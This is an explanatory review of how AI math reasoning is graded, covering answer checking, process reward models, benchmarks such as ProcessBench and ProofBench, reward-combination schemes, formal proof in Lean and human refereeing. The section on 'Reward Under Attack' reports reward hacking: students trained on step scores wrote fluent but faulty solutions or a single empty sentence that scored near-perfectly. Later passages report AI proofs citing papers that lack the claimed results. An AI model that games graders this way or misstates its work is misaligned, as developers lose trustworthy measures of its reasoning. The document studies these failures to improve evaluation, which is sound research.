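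Lucky answers, which are right despite wrong reasoning, affect comparisons between models more when they are common. In the physics test by Yeadon and colleagues, removing the two lucky answers would lower the models' combined accuracy from 65% to 64%. On olympiad problems, where people found flaws in half of the small models' right answers, removing the flawed ones could easily change the models' ranking.

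In training, it also matters whether a method works on new problems, and checking answers can expose some unsound methods without anyone reading the steps. If a test repeats the counting problem with ten upper limits chosen at random, the rounding rule gets all ten right only 16% of the time. But if the solver relies on a pattern that always holds but that they never proved, more problems of the same kind won't expose the gap, because every answer will be right.

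## How does step-by-step grading work, and does it beat answer checking?

Step grading can detect when a right answer relies on an unproved pattern or a false rule. Developers use process reward models, which score individual steps, to choose among several solutions, find the first mistake in a solution, and reward a model during training. Good results on one of these tasks often don't carry over to the others.

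### Where step labels come from

Step-by-step grading first requires marking where each step begins and ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their solver to write each step on its own line. Other models break lines less regularly, so in *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model re-split each solution into logically complete steps.

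The most direct way to label steps is to ask people. Lightman and colleagues built a collection called PRM800K by paying labelers to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and usually stopped at the first negative one. They used neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading.

These labelers could see the correct final answer. For ProcessBench, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics. The annotators still hesitated over hard problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even human step labels therefore tend to rely on a known answer or solution.

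A cheaper method grades steps using only the answer key. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it eight times and compared the eight answers with the key. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Both labels measure whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true.

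Continuation labels share the main weakness of answer checking, since they can give credit to unsound steps that lead to the right answer. In the counting problem, suppose a solver writes that 83 integers are divisible by 2 or 3. If one of the eight continuations notices the overlap and gets 67, this wrong step gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.125. The unsound steps in the rounding solution get soft labels close to 1, because nearly every continuation from 66.67 will round to 67.

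They can also mark correct steps as wrong. If the model that writes the continuations succeeds from a correct step only 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time, and the step gets a 0. This happens mostly on hard problems.

Some researchers label steps without relying on people or continuations. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that uses formal verification tools such as Isabelle to test the logic of a step directly.

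### Combining the step scores

To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. The table shows three common rules applied to invented scores.

| Solution | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.70 | **0.63** | 0.90 |
| C | 0.9, 0.3, 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.26 | **0.95** |

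The minimum ranks A highest because A has no weak step. The product ranks B highest, largely because B is short. The last-step rule ranks C highest despite its doubtful second step.

Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. They noted that this slightly penalizes long solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues used the lowest step score instead. The choice made little difference when Lightman and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The product gave right answers to 78.2% of problems and the minimum to 77.6%.

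The last-step rule suits a model that predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove that a model learns this prediction if every step of a solution gets the same label in training, 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When training minimizes the squared error, the best score for a partial solution is the average label of all the solutions that begin that way. If 7 of 10 solutions with the same opening end in the right answer, the opening should score 0.7. A low score in the middle followed by a high one at the end may therefore just mean that the solver recovered from a bad position.

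### Choosing among solutions

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training, using grade-school problems from GSM8K. They trained one 70-billion-parameter model only on whether its answers were right and another to imitate solutions written by people. Each model generated 96 solutions per problem, and they selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

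The study tested two reward models. The outcome reward model learned from final answers that a program had checked against the answer key. The process reward model also learned from human step labels on 1,560 solutions.

| How the solver learned | What chose the solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
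| From human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Learning from human solutions barely reduced wrong answers, but it greatly reduced how often a correct answer was reached through wrong steps. The choice between the two reward models mattered much less. The last column is also imprecise, since the figure in the bottom row is 0.5% if both annotators must agree on an error and 6.5% if only one has to find it.

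The outcome reward model did surprisingly well at avoiding bad steps. Its step scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing sound steps was easier for the model to learn than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps are less likely to lead to a bad outcome.

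Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more step labels. Their process reward model clearly beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting on 500 problems from MATH, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it got 72.9% right when choosing among 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

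The two reward models had learned from different solutions, though. The process reward model had trained on solutions labeled by people, mostly wrong ones that an earlier version of the model had rated highly. The outcome reward model had trained on a random set about ten times as large. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers.

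| Label | What it tells the small reward model |
|---|---|
| Step labels | which step the large model considers the first wrong one, if any |
| Overall verdict | whether the large model accepts every step |
| Answer check | whether the final answer matches the key |

The small models then chose among 500 solutions per problem. Training on step labels gave the best results regardless of the amount of training data, and training on the overall verdict worked noticeably better than training on the answer check.

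Step labels beat both kinds of outcome label, though Lightman and colleagues say it isn't clear which kind is the fairer baseline. They prefer the overall verdict because they think MATH exaggerates how often bad reasoning reaches the right answer, but they leave the choice to readers. The overall verdict is better for measuring how much it helps to know where the error is, since the same grader supplies both the verdict and the step labels. The answer check is more relevant to a developer who already has an answer key, because it takes almost no work.

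The reward models chose solutions without seeing the answer key, and the researchers then used the key to check their choices. The experiment therefore shows only which labels best prepare a model to grade problems that have no key. When there is a key, a program can use it to pick a right answer whenever the sample contains one, and no reward model can do better than that.

Continuation labels also help with choosing among solutions. Math-Shepherd used a process reward model trained on these labels to choose among 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B for each problem in MATH-500. The chosen solutions were right 47.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for majority voting. The lead was larger with LLaMA2-70B, where the process reward model scored 44.5%, the outcome reward model 40.4% and majority voting 39.4%.

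### Finding the first error

Answer checking can't show where a solution went wrong. ProcessBench measures how well models can find errors by reading the steps. It contains 3,400 solutions, half of them with right final answers. For each one, the model must identify the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none.

Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

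F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

With a = 60% and b = 90%, F1 is 72%. A grader that passes everything has a = 0 and scores 0.

The table gives results from ProcessBench and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). Omni-MATH contains the olympiad problems on which graders generally do worst.

| Grader | Training for grading | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
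|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | continuation labels | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | none | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | none | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Instruct | none | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | final-answer labels (TIPS) | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | none | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

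The first two rows use the same base model. Continuation labels worked almost as well as human labels on grade-school problems but failed badly on olympiad problems. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the labels depend on the abilities of the model that wrote the continuations, and because many solutions to hard problems reach the right answer through wrong steps.

TIPS, a method Fan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, uses no step labels. They used a variant of GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. For each solution, the model reasoned in writing, marked every step as right or wrong, and then did the same for the final answer. It received a reward of 1 if its mark for the final answer was accurate and 0 if not. The step marks did not affect the reward, but the model's score for locating errors rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

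Better problem-solving explains little of this improvement. The trained model's accuracy on the 2026 AIME competition rose only from 80.0% to 80.8%. A 30-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 86.7% of those problems but scored only 80.3 on ProcessBench. Earlier experiments showed that models that solve problems better usually judge reasoning better too, but a model can evidently learn to judge much better without getting much better at solving.

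Part of the gain may come from learning when to call a step wrong. Before training, the model scored 52.1 on grade-school problems and 70.1 on the harder MATH problems. A model that solves most AIME problems surely understands grade-school arithmetic, so its lower score there may have come from marking acceptable steps as wrong.

The written reasoning was essential. A related model gained 0.7 points when Fan and colleagues trained it to give only the marks, and 13.9 when it reasoned first. But the reasoning version didn't always explain an error accurately, even when it located the error correctly. Two annotators checked 60 of its verdicts and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 and given an accurate explanation in 38 of those 47.

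ProcessBench scores don't cover the most ambiguous errors, because the benchmark discards about 30% of the solutions that people examined, where too few annotators agreed. All the solutions come from models from 2024 or earlier, and current models may make subtler mistakes. The comparison also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well score higher than TIPS.

Being better at locating errors did little to help graders choose solutions. Fan and colleagues had graders pick one of eight solutions to each problem from five mathematics sets. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked a right answer for 72.8% of problems and the TIPS version for 73.3%, although their ProcessBench scores differ by 25 points. Majority voting got 67.8%. Answer checking would get 78.1%, because at least one of the eight solutions had the right answer for that share of problems.

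### Rewarding steps in training

Rewarding each step can give a model more information than a single reward at the end, and early results were encouraging. Wang, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning and measured its accuracy on MATH.

| Training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% |
| Imitating its own right answers | 29.9% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | 31.3% |
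| Scores from a process reward model | 33.0% |

This shows that step scores can be a useful reward. It doesn't show that they beat the answer key in reinforcement learning, because Wang, Li and colleagues used the key only to label data for the two reward models and to filter solutions for imitation.

Uesato and colleagues did include a reward for matching the answer key. They repeatedly sampled solutions from a model that had been trained to imitate human ones, selected some using the key or a reward model, and trained the model on those. The model initially got 41.1% of its answers wrong when it wrote one solution per problem. This fell to 35.0% with the key, 34.4% with the process reward model and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. Step labels gave almost no advantage over the key in this test, although the process reward model had only a small set of them to learn from.

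Step scores can also fail completely as a reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024 problems, once with a process reward model from Skywork and once with one from Qwen. They summarize the results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

The two runs failed in different ways. Under Skywork's model, the student learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. Reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. Under Qwen's model, reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero, because the student wrote only a single introductory sentence with no mathematics in it.

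The rules for combining scores help explain the second failure. Tiwari and colleagues graded each solution by its last step's score when they used Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success, and by its lowest step score when they used Qwen's, which is designed to find the first error. A response that makes no mathematical claim contains no error, so its lowest step score can be perfect even though an answer check would have given it 0.

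### Do these models only detect fluency?

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency rather than check reasoning. Their evidence includes tests that required no training, in which they altered solutions and measured how the scores changed. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Qwen's model | Skywork's model |
|---|---|---|
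| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Making the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Adding a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Changing numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swapping in another question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both models ignored changes of style and missed some corrupted logic, though of different kinds. Qwen's model reacted strongly to most false assumptions, while Skywork's often missed them. The evidence on swapped questions is inconsistent. The paper's text says Skywork's model reliably penalized them and Qwen's mostly didn't, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen's.

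The rewording test can't distinguish a grader that checks the reasoning from one that judges only fluency. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which presumably read as smoothly as the originals, so either grader would give them the same score. Changing the numbers in the question is a better test because the solution, and therefore its fluency, stays the same. A grader that judged only fluency would not have changed its score, but both models lowered theirs, Qwen's by 0.85, so they must compare at least some of the solution with the question.

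Skywork's tolerance of false assumptions may also be partly reasonable. Its model predicts whether the solution will reach the right answer, and an assumption that no later step uses doesn't change whether it does. In the paper's example, the solver assumes for no reason that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before.

Style mattered more once a student had trained on the scores. Skywork's model gave the student's solutions to AIME 2025 problems an average reward of 0.246 before training and 0.641 after. When the researchers reworded the trained student's solutions, the average fell to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after the rewording, but it can't reflect much real improvement, since accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

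These process reward models check some features of a solution and miss others, and a student trained on their scores can learn to exploit what they miss. The models in the experiments were also small. The process reward models had 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the student could solve almost no AIME problems before training. There was no matching run that rewarded correct final answers or used easier problems, so it is hard to say how much a better reward could have improved accuracy. Math-Shepherd's gains on easier problems suggest that a process reward model can sometimes work as a reward.

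### Does a model need step labels to learn?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that rewarding every step gives a learner less extra information over a single reward at the end than one might expect. They treat the total reward for a solution as the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. If the same steps appear in many solutions, a learner can work out the hidden rewards from the totals.

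For example, suppose that solutions made of steps a and b earn 2, those made of a and c earn 1, and those made of b and c also earn 1. Then a and b must be worth 1 each and c must be worth 0. With noisier data and many more steps, the learner looks for the step rewards that best fit all the totals. The resulting error in predicting how well a new model will do is at most proportional to

√(H³ × C / n),

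where H is the number of steps, n is the number of solutions, and C measures how much more often the new model takes some step than the model that produced the data. (The full formula also has a term for the number of possible reward functions.) If the data rarely include a step that the new model often takes, C is large and the guarantee is weak. Doubling the number of steps can require eight times as many solutions.

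*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that a learner trying to find one faulty step among n needs about n / ln n times as many examples when it sees only the final result as when it has step labels. That ratio is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This is compatible with the result from Jia and colleagues, which allows the number of extra examples needed without step labels to grow with the number of steps.

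A continuation label estimates the chance of success after a step. Jia and colleagues also show that using this chance as the reward can lead to a worse model, whereas the change in the chance that the step brings about, called the advantage, is a safe reward. For example, if a solver with a 90% chance of success repeats its last line, its chance is still 90%. A reward equal to the chance gives the useless line 0.9, while the advantage gives it zero.

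These theorems concern how well a model learns to earn the total reward. If that reward is a right answer, they don't promise that the steps will be sound. Fan and colleagues offer a separate argument for why TIPS learned to judge steps from final answers. They measure uncertainty in bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit, and prove that

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L.

The left side is how much the model's written reasoning reveals about which steps are right. U is the uncertainty about the final answer before the model reasons, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate, and L is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the model knew which steps were right.

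Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common, and the model can't tell them apart before reasoning and misjudges 10% of them afterward. Then U is 1 and E is 0.47. Based on the counts in ProcessBench, L is at most 0.11 for grade-school problems, where a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so the reasoning must contain at least 0.42 bits of information about the steps. For Omni-MATH, L could be as high as 0.70, so the formula guarantees no such information. TIPS still scored 80.0 on those problems, so the method works better than the theory guarantees.

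The method doesn't work for every model. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way, it quickly became better at judging final answers, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. It had probably found a shortcut for spotting wrong answers without checking the steps carefully. Gains were also smaller for software agents, at 2.5 to 5.4 points, because an agent can fail by leaving out an action, in which case there is no wrong step to find.

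Whether step labels are worth collecting depends mostly on their cost. For 20-step solutions, *The Deterministic Horizon* implies that they are worthwhile only if labeling every step costs less than 6.7 times as much as labeling the final answer. With an answer key, a program can label final answers at almost no cost, while step labels require trained people or, with Math-Shepherd's method, 160 generated continuations per solution.

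## Which combinations of answer checking and reasoning grading work?

A developer who has an answer key can still grade the reasoning. Combining the two grades is the hard part, because under some rules convincing steps can make up for a wrong answer.

### Adding the scores or using the answer as a gate

Suppose a grader scores reasoning from 0 to 1. It gives 0.3 to a terse solution with the right answer and 0.95 to a polished solution with a wrong answer. A weighted sum adds each solution's weighted reasoning and answer scores, while a gate counts the reasoning score only if the answer is right.

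| Rule | Terse, right answer | Polished, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sum: 30% answer, 70% reasoning | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Sum: 50% answer, 50% reasoning | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Gate: 0 if wrong, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5 × reasoning | 0.65 | 0 |

The wrong solution scores higher under the scheme from *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, which gives reasoning 70% of the weight and the answer 30%. This can happen only when reasoning carries more than half the weight.

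Equal weights keep the right solution ahead, but training can still reinforce the polished wrong one, because GRPO compares each reward with the group average. Suppose the group contains six more wrong solutions, each with a reasoning score of 0.4. With equal weights, each gets a reward of 0.2, and the average for all eight solutions is 0.29. The polished wrong solution is well above that, so training makes it more probable. With the gate, the average is 0.08 and every wrong solution falls below it.

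*StructReward* (2026), a method for training models that reason about images as well as text, uses a gate of this kind:

reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency).

Here "answer" is 1 or 0, "steps" measures how well the solution matches reference steps, and "consistency" checks that the last result agrees with the stated answer. If the answer is wrong, the last term is zero. If all three solutions to the counting problem have the right format, the double-counting solution gets 0.10, the rounding solution 0.35 and the sound solution up to 1.21.

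A gate that gives credit for reasoning only when the final answer is marked correct has the faults of both graders. If the parser misses a correct answer, the solution loses its credit for reasoning too. A valid but unusual argument may match few of the reference steps and score no better than a lucky guess.

One experiment favors grading the steps over checking the answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a small model with different weighted sums of the two scores and tested it on GSM8K, where the untrained model scored 33.1%.

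| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The paper's explanation is that a small model learns more from frequent feedback than from a single reward at the end. But giving steps a tenth of the weight lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while giving them half raised it, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gaps. The test also used grade-school problems, where a wrong step nearly always leads to a wrong answer, so convincing steps rarely conflict with the answer key. The risk of conflict is greater on harder problems, which the test doesn't cover.

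### Keeping step scores from overruling the answer

A gate gives a student nothing to learn from when every answer in a group is wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses step scores only for those groups and the answer key alone for all others, a rule from a method called VeriGate. A wrong solution therefore can't score higher than a right one. But most all-wrong groups come from hard problems, where step scores are least reliable.

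Across six mathematics tests, the student's average accuracy was 59.2% before training and 63.0% after training on the answer key alone. The paper compared several process reward models, and only its own raised the average substantially above 63.0%. Restricting when step scores count doesn't make up for a mediocre process reward model.

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) does nearly the opposite and gives step rewards the most weight when the student usually succeeds. In a solution with the right answer, each correct passage of reasoning earns r and each incorrect one loses r, where

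r = α × share of the group's answers that are right,

and α sets the overall strength. With α = 1, r is 0.125 if one of eight answers is right and 0.875 if seven are. A struggling student can therefore experiment without much penalty, while a successful one loses more for bad steps. This fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that lucky solutions help early in training and do harm later. In a solution with a wrong answer, the method penalizes only the passages that led to that answer, because an idea the solver dropped may have been a good one.

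*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores in every group. It adds each solution's step score to its advantage from answer checking. If the answer is wrong, it first subtracts the average step score of the group's wrong solutions, so step scores don't change the average advantage of wrong solutions.

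Their example asks for the largest value of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) when all four variables are positive. The answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. One solution assumed that the variables were equal and got 0.75. Its steps read well and scored 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions in its group, cut its bonus to 0.093.

Suppose only one of the eight answers in that group is right and the bonus has a weight of 1. Answer checking alone gives each wrong solution an advantage of −0.35. Adding the full step score would raise this solution's advantage to +0.38, so training would reinforce it. With the smaller bonus, its advantage stays negative, at −0.26. But if all eight answers were wrong, it would have a small positive advantage.

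Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student this way, and it scored 74.9% on MATH-500. Answer-only training reached 69.7%, even though it sampled twice as many solutions per problem. This comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the subtraction contributed. The subtraction changes what the student learns, because it removes a bonus that all wrong solutions share and that makes them more probable as a class. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that it leaves the average training update unchanged and only reduces noise, but then it couldn't remove a bias toward wrong solutions.

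Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, set rewards using only the answer key and use step scores to choose which solutions to train on. They sample more solutions than they need. Among those with right answers, they keep the ones with the highest average step scores. Among those with wrong answers, they keep either a random selection or the ones with the lowest averages. They also keep the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible. For example, if five of eight solutions have right answers and there is room for four, they keep two with right answers and two with wrong ones.

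The filter is fairly weak. Claude found flawed reasoning behind 26% of the right answers in a sample from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Discarding the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would remove 50%. The flawed share fell only from 26% to 18%, and about 65% of the discarded solutions were sound. Even so, Ye and colleagues report gains almost 2% larger than competing methods achieve with the same amount of computing.

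Filtering also limits the damage from fluent wrong solutions, since they never earn a positive reward. But the version that keeps the wrong solutions with the worst steps may drop fluent ones from the training data without their being penalized.

### Marking schemes for proofs

Many competition problems ask for a proof, so there is no final answer to check. A grader can use a marking scheme and a reference solution instead. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much each helps. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7.

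Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the official solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. For a problem about polynomials, the scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three further steps. It gives nothing for merely stating theorems or checking examples. It also limits the total to 5 points if the last lemma, an intermediate result the proof needs, is flawed, so good work elsewhere can't fully make up for the flaw.

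The table shows how far six judges were from the experts' scores on average, in points.

| Judge | No extra material | Model solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

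The proofs in the dataset averaged 2.41 points, so a judge that gave every proof 0 would be off by about 2.4 on average. Without a marking scheme or model solution, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o had larger errors than that. The marking scheme helped every judge more than the model solution did. Adding the model solution to the scheme helped only o3. The other five judges gave higher scores and became slightly less accurate, perhaps because they gave credit to proofs that resembled the model solution.

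The scheme helps the judge partly because these experts graded from the same schemes, so it shows how they divided the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its accuracy fell.

The scheme and the model solution mattered most for polished but wrong proofs. Without them, o3 gave a proof of one Putnam problem 7 out of 7, calling it "essentially correct". With them, it found that the proof relied on an inequality that doesn't always hold, and gave it 1. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which o3's two scores differed most and found that 80% combined sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error.

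A more structured grading procedure helped weaker judges but not the strongest, o3. Having o4-mini list a solution's errors before scoring it reduced its average scoring error from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but the same procedure raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Telling judges to follow the grading scheme strictly also helped o4-mini and Gemini but hurt o3, which did better when it could give credit for valid alternative methods.

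The best grader, ProofGrader, takes the median of five scores from o3, which is given the grading scheme and the model solution. Ma and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for the best possible picks. When o3 could only label proofs correct or incorrect, the proofs it picked averaged 2.48, barely better than picking at random. A judge that gives only two grades can't rank the proofs within each grade, which matters when few proofs are complete.

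ProofBench contains only proofs written by models, and judges did worse on students' work in *RealMath-Eval*. No judge gave the exact score to more than 38% of the students' solutions, while a second human grader matched the first on 82% of a sample. Rewriting the solutions in a different style did not close the gap between students' and models' work, so untidy writing is not the main cause. Students' reasoning steps were also much harder for a language model to predict than other models' steps, so judges may rely partly on familiar kinds of mistake.

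Judges are also lenient on university-level proofs. In *QEDBench* (2026), four judges inflated proof scores by an average of up to 0.18 to 0.36, depending on the judge, on a scale where the best solver's proofs averaged 0.91.

### Testing a solution by its consequences

A solution's method can be tested without reading its steps. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) show a model a problem and one candidate solution, then have it solve a related problem with a known answer. The candidate's score is the share of 64 attempts that the model gets right. The model should do better on the related problem after seeing a sound method than after seeing a wrong one, which should mislead it.

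One of their problems asks for a number associated with an algebraic structure. A wrong solution confuses two kinds of object and gets 170 instead of 11,504. A related problem asks for the corresponding number for a different structure. If the model copies the confusion, it gets that problem wrong too.

Mathematicians wrote 70 research-level problems for the study, with up to two related problems for each. Each original problem had nine solutions written by models, four of them correct, and one correct solution written by an expert. The table shows how often the highest-scoring solution was correct when the same model judged the solutions directly and when it attempted the related problems.

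| Model | Judging directly | Solving related problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 61.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62.6% | 73.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.1% | 74.6% |

A random pick from the models' solutions would be right 44% of the time, or 50% with the expert's included. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because each judge also graded every solution 64 times.

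The consequence test is much fairer to terse solutions. GPT-OSS-120B scored the expert's solution above the average wrong one on only 49% of problems when used as a judge, but on 83% with the consequence test. Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that the judge had rated above average and the consequence test had rated below average. In 71% of them, the solver had left out steps needed to follow the argument. These solutions looked convincing but gave the model little to use on another problem.

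The related problems have to be the right difficulty, because the model solves ones that are too easy and fails ones that are too hard, whatever solution it sees. On a set of easier contest problems, GPT-OSS-20B's top choice was correct 93.5% of the time when it judged directly and 85.6% when it used related problems.

The consequence test can also pass flawed reasoning that happens to give the right answer, which is the main weakness of answer checking. Suppose the related problem for the counting example has an upper limit of 50, so the correct count is 33. A model that copies the double-counting method gets 41, which exposes the error. But a model that copies the rounding rule takes two thirds of 50, rounds to 33 and passes.

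Someone still has to supply the answers to the related problems. Mathematicians received about $600 for each original problem with its variants and solutions. A developer who already has the answer to the original problem can check answers to that problem directly, then use related problems to test whether the method works elsewhere.

### Formal proof

A proof assistant such as Lean checks reasoning exactly. The solver writes the claim and the proof in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Persuasive wording has no effect, and a missing step makes the check fail. Lean would reject any proof that the answer to the counting problem is 83, or that the rounding rule always works.

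People still have to check that the formal claim means the same as the original one. The original question was about the numbers from 1 to 100, but Lean's standard range of 100 whole numbers runs from 0 to 99. Both ranges contain 67 numbers divisible by 2 or 3, because the second only replaces 100 with 0, and both are divisible by 2. Lean would accept a correct proof of the count for 0 to 99, even though that is the wrong range.

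In August 2026, OpenAI published AI results on ten open problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem and judge whether the result matters. Formal checking also can't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive said that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions already in the literature.

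The work of checking statements grows with the number of results. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean certificate. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, which are often easy to check by calculation. Most of the others were general proofs, for which a certificate saves much more work because a mathematician has to examine only the statement and its definitions. These are usually far shorter than the proof.

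A benchmark can reduce this work further by giving every system the same formal statements, so people have to check each one only once. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom had five AI models try to prove or disprove 68 open conjectures in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% and the others resolved none. Like rule-based answer checking, this grading errs by being too strict, because a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalize it in Lean gets no credit.

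### What human referees add

The First Proof project grades ordinary written proofs by hand. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 39 proofs that four AI systems wrote for ten unpublished research problems. Thirty mathematicians refereed the proofs. Two or three read each proof without knowing which system had written it, and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or fit only for rejection.

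Proofs in the top two categories passed. When a proof contained an error, referees asked whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without checking the correction. If so, the proof needed only minor revisions. A correct and comprehensible proof passed no matter how poor its writing or citations were.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. Referees repeatedly found that the AI systems had worked through routine parts in detail but rushed the hardest steps. Some proofs cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result, and one relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample. Lean would have rejected all of these proofs.

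The referees made other decisions that a formal check could not. One problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who posed it had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The AI system ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed this partial answer. Lean could check each claim, but not whether together they answer the question well enough. Referees also noticed that correct proofs for another problem closely followed a published paper without properly crediting it.

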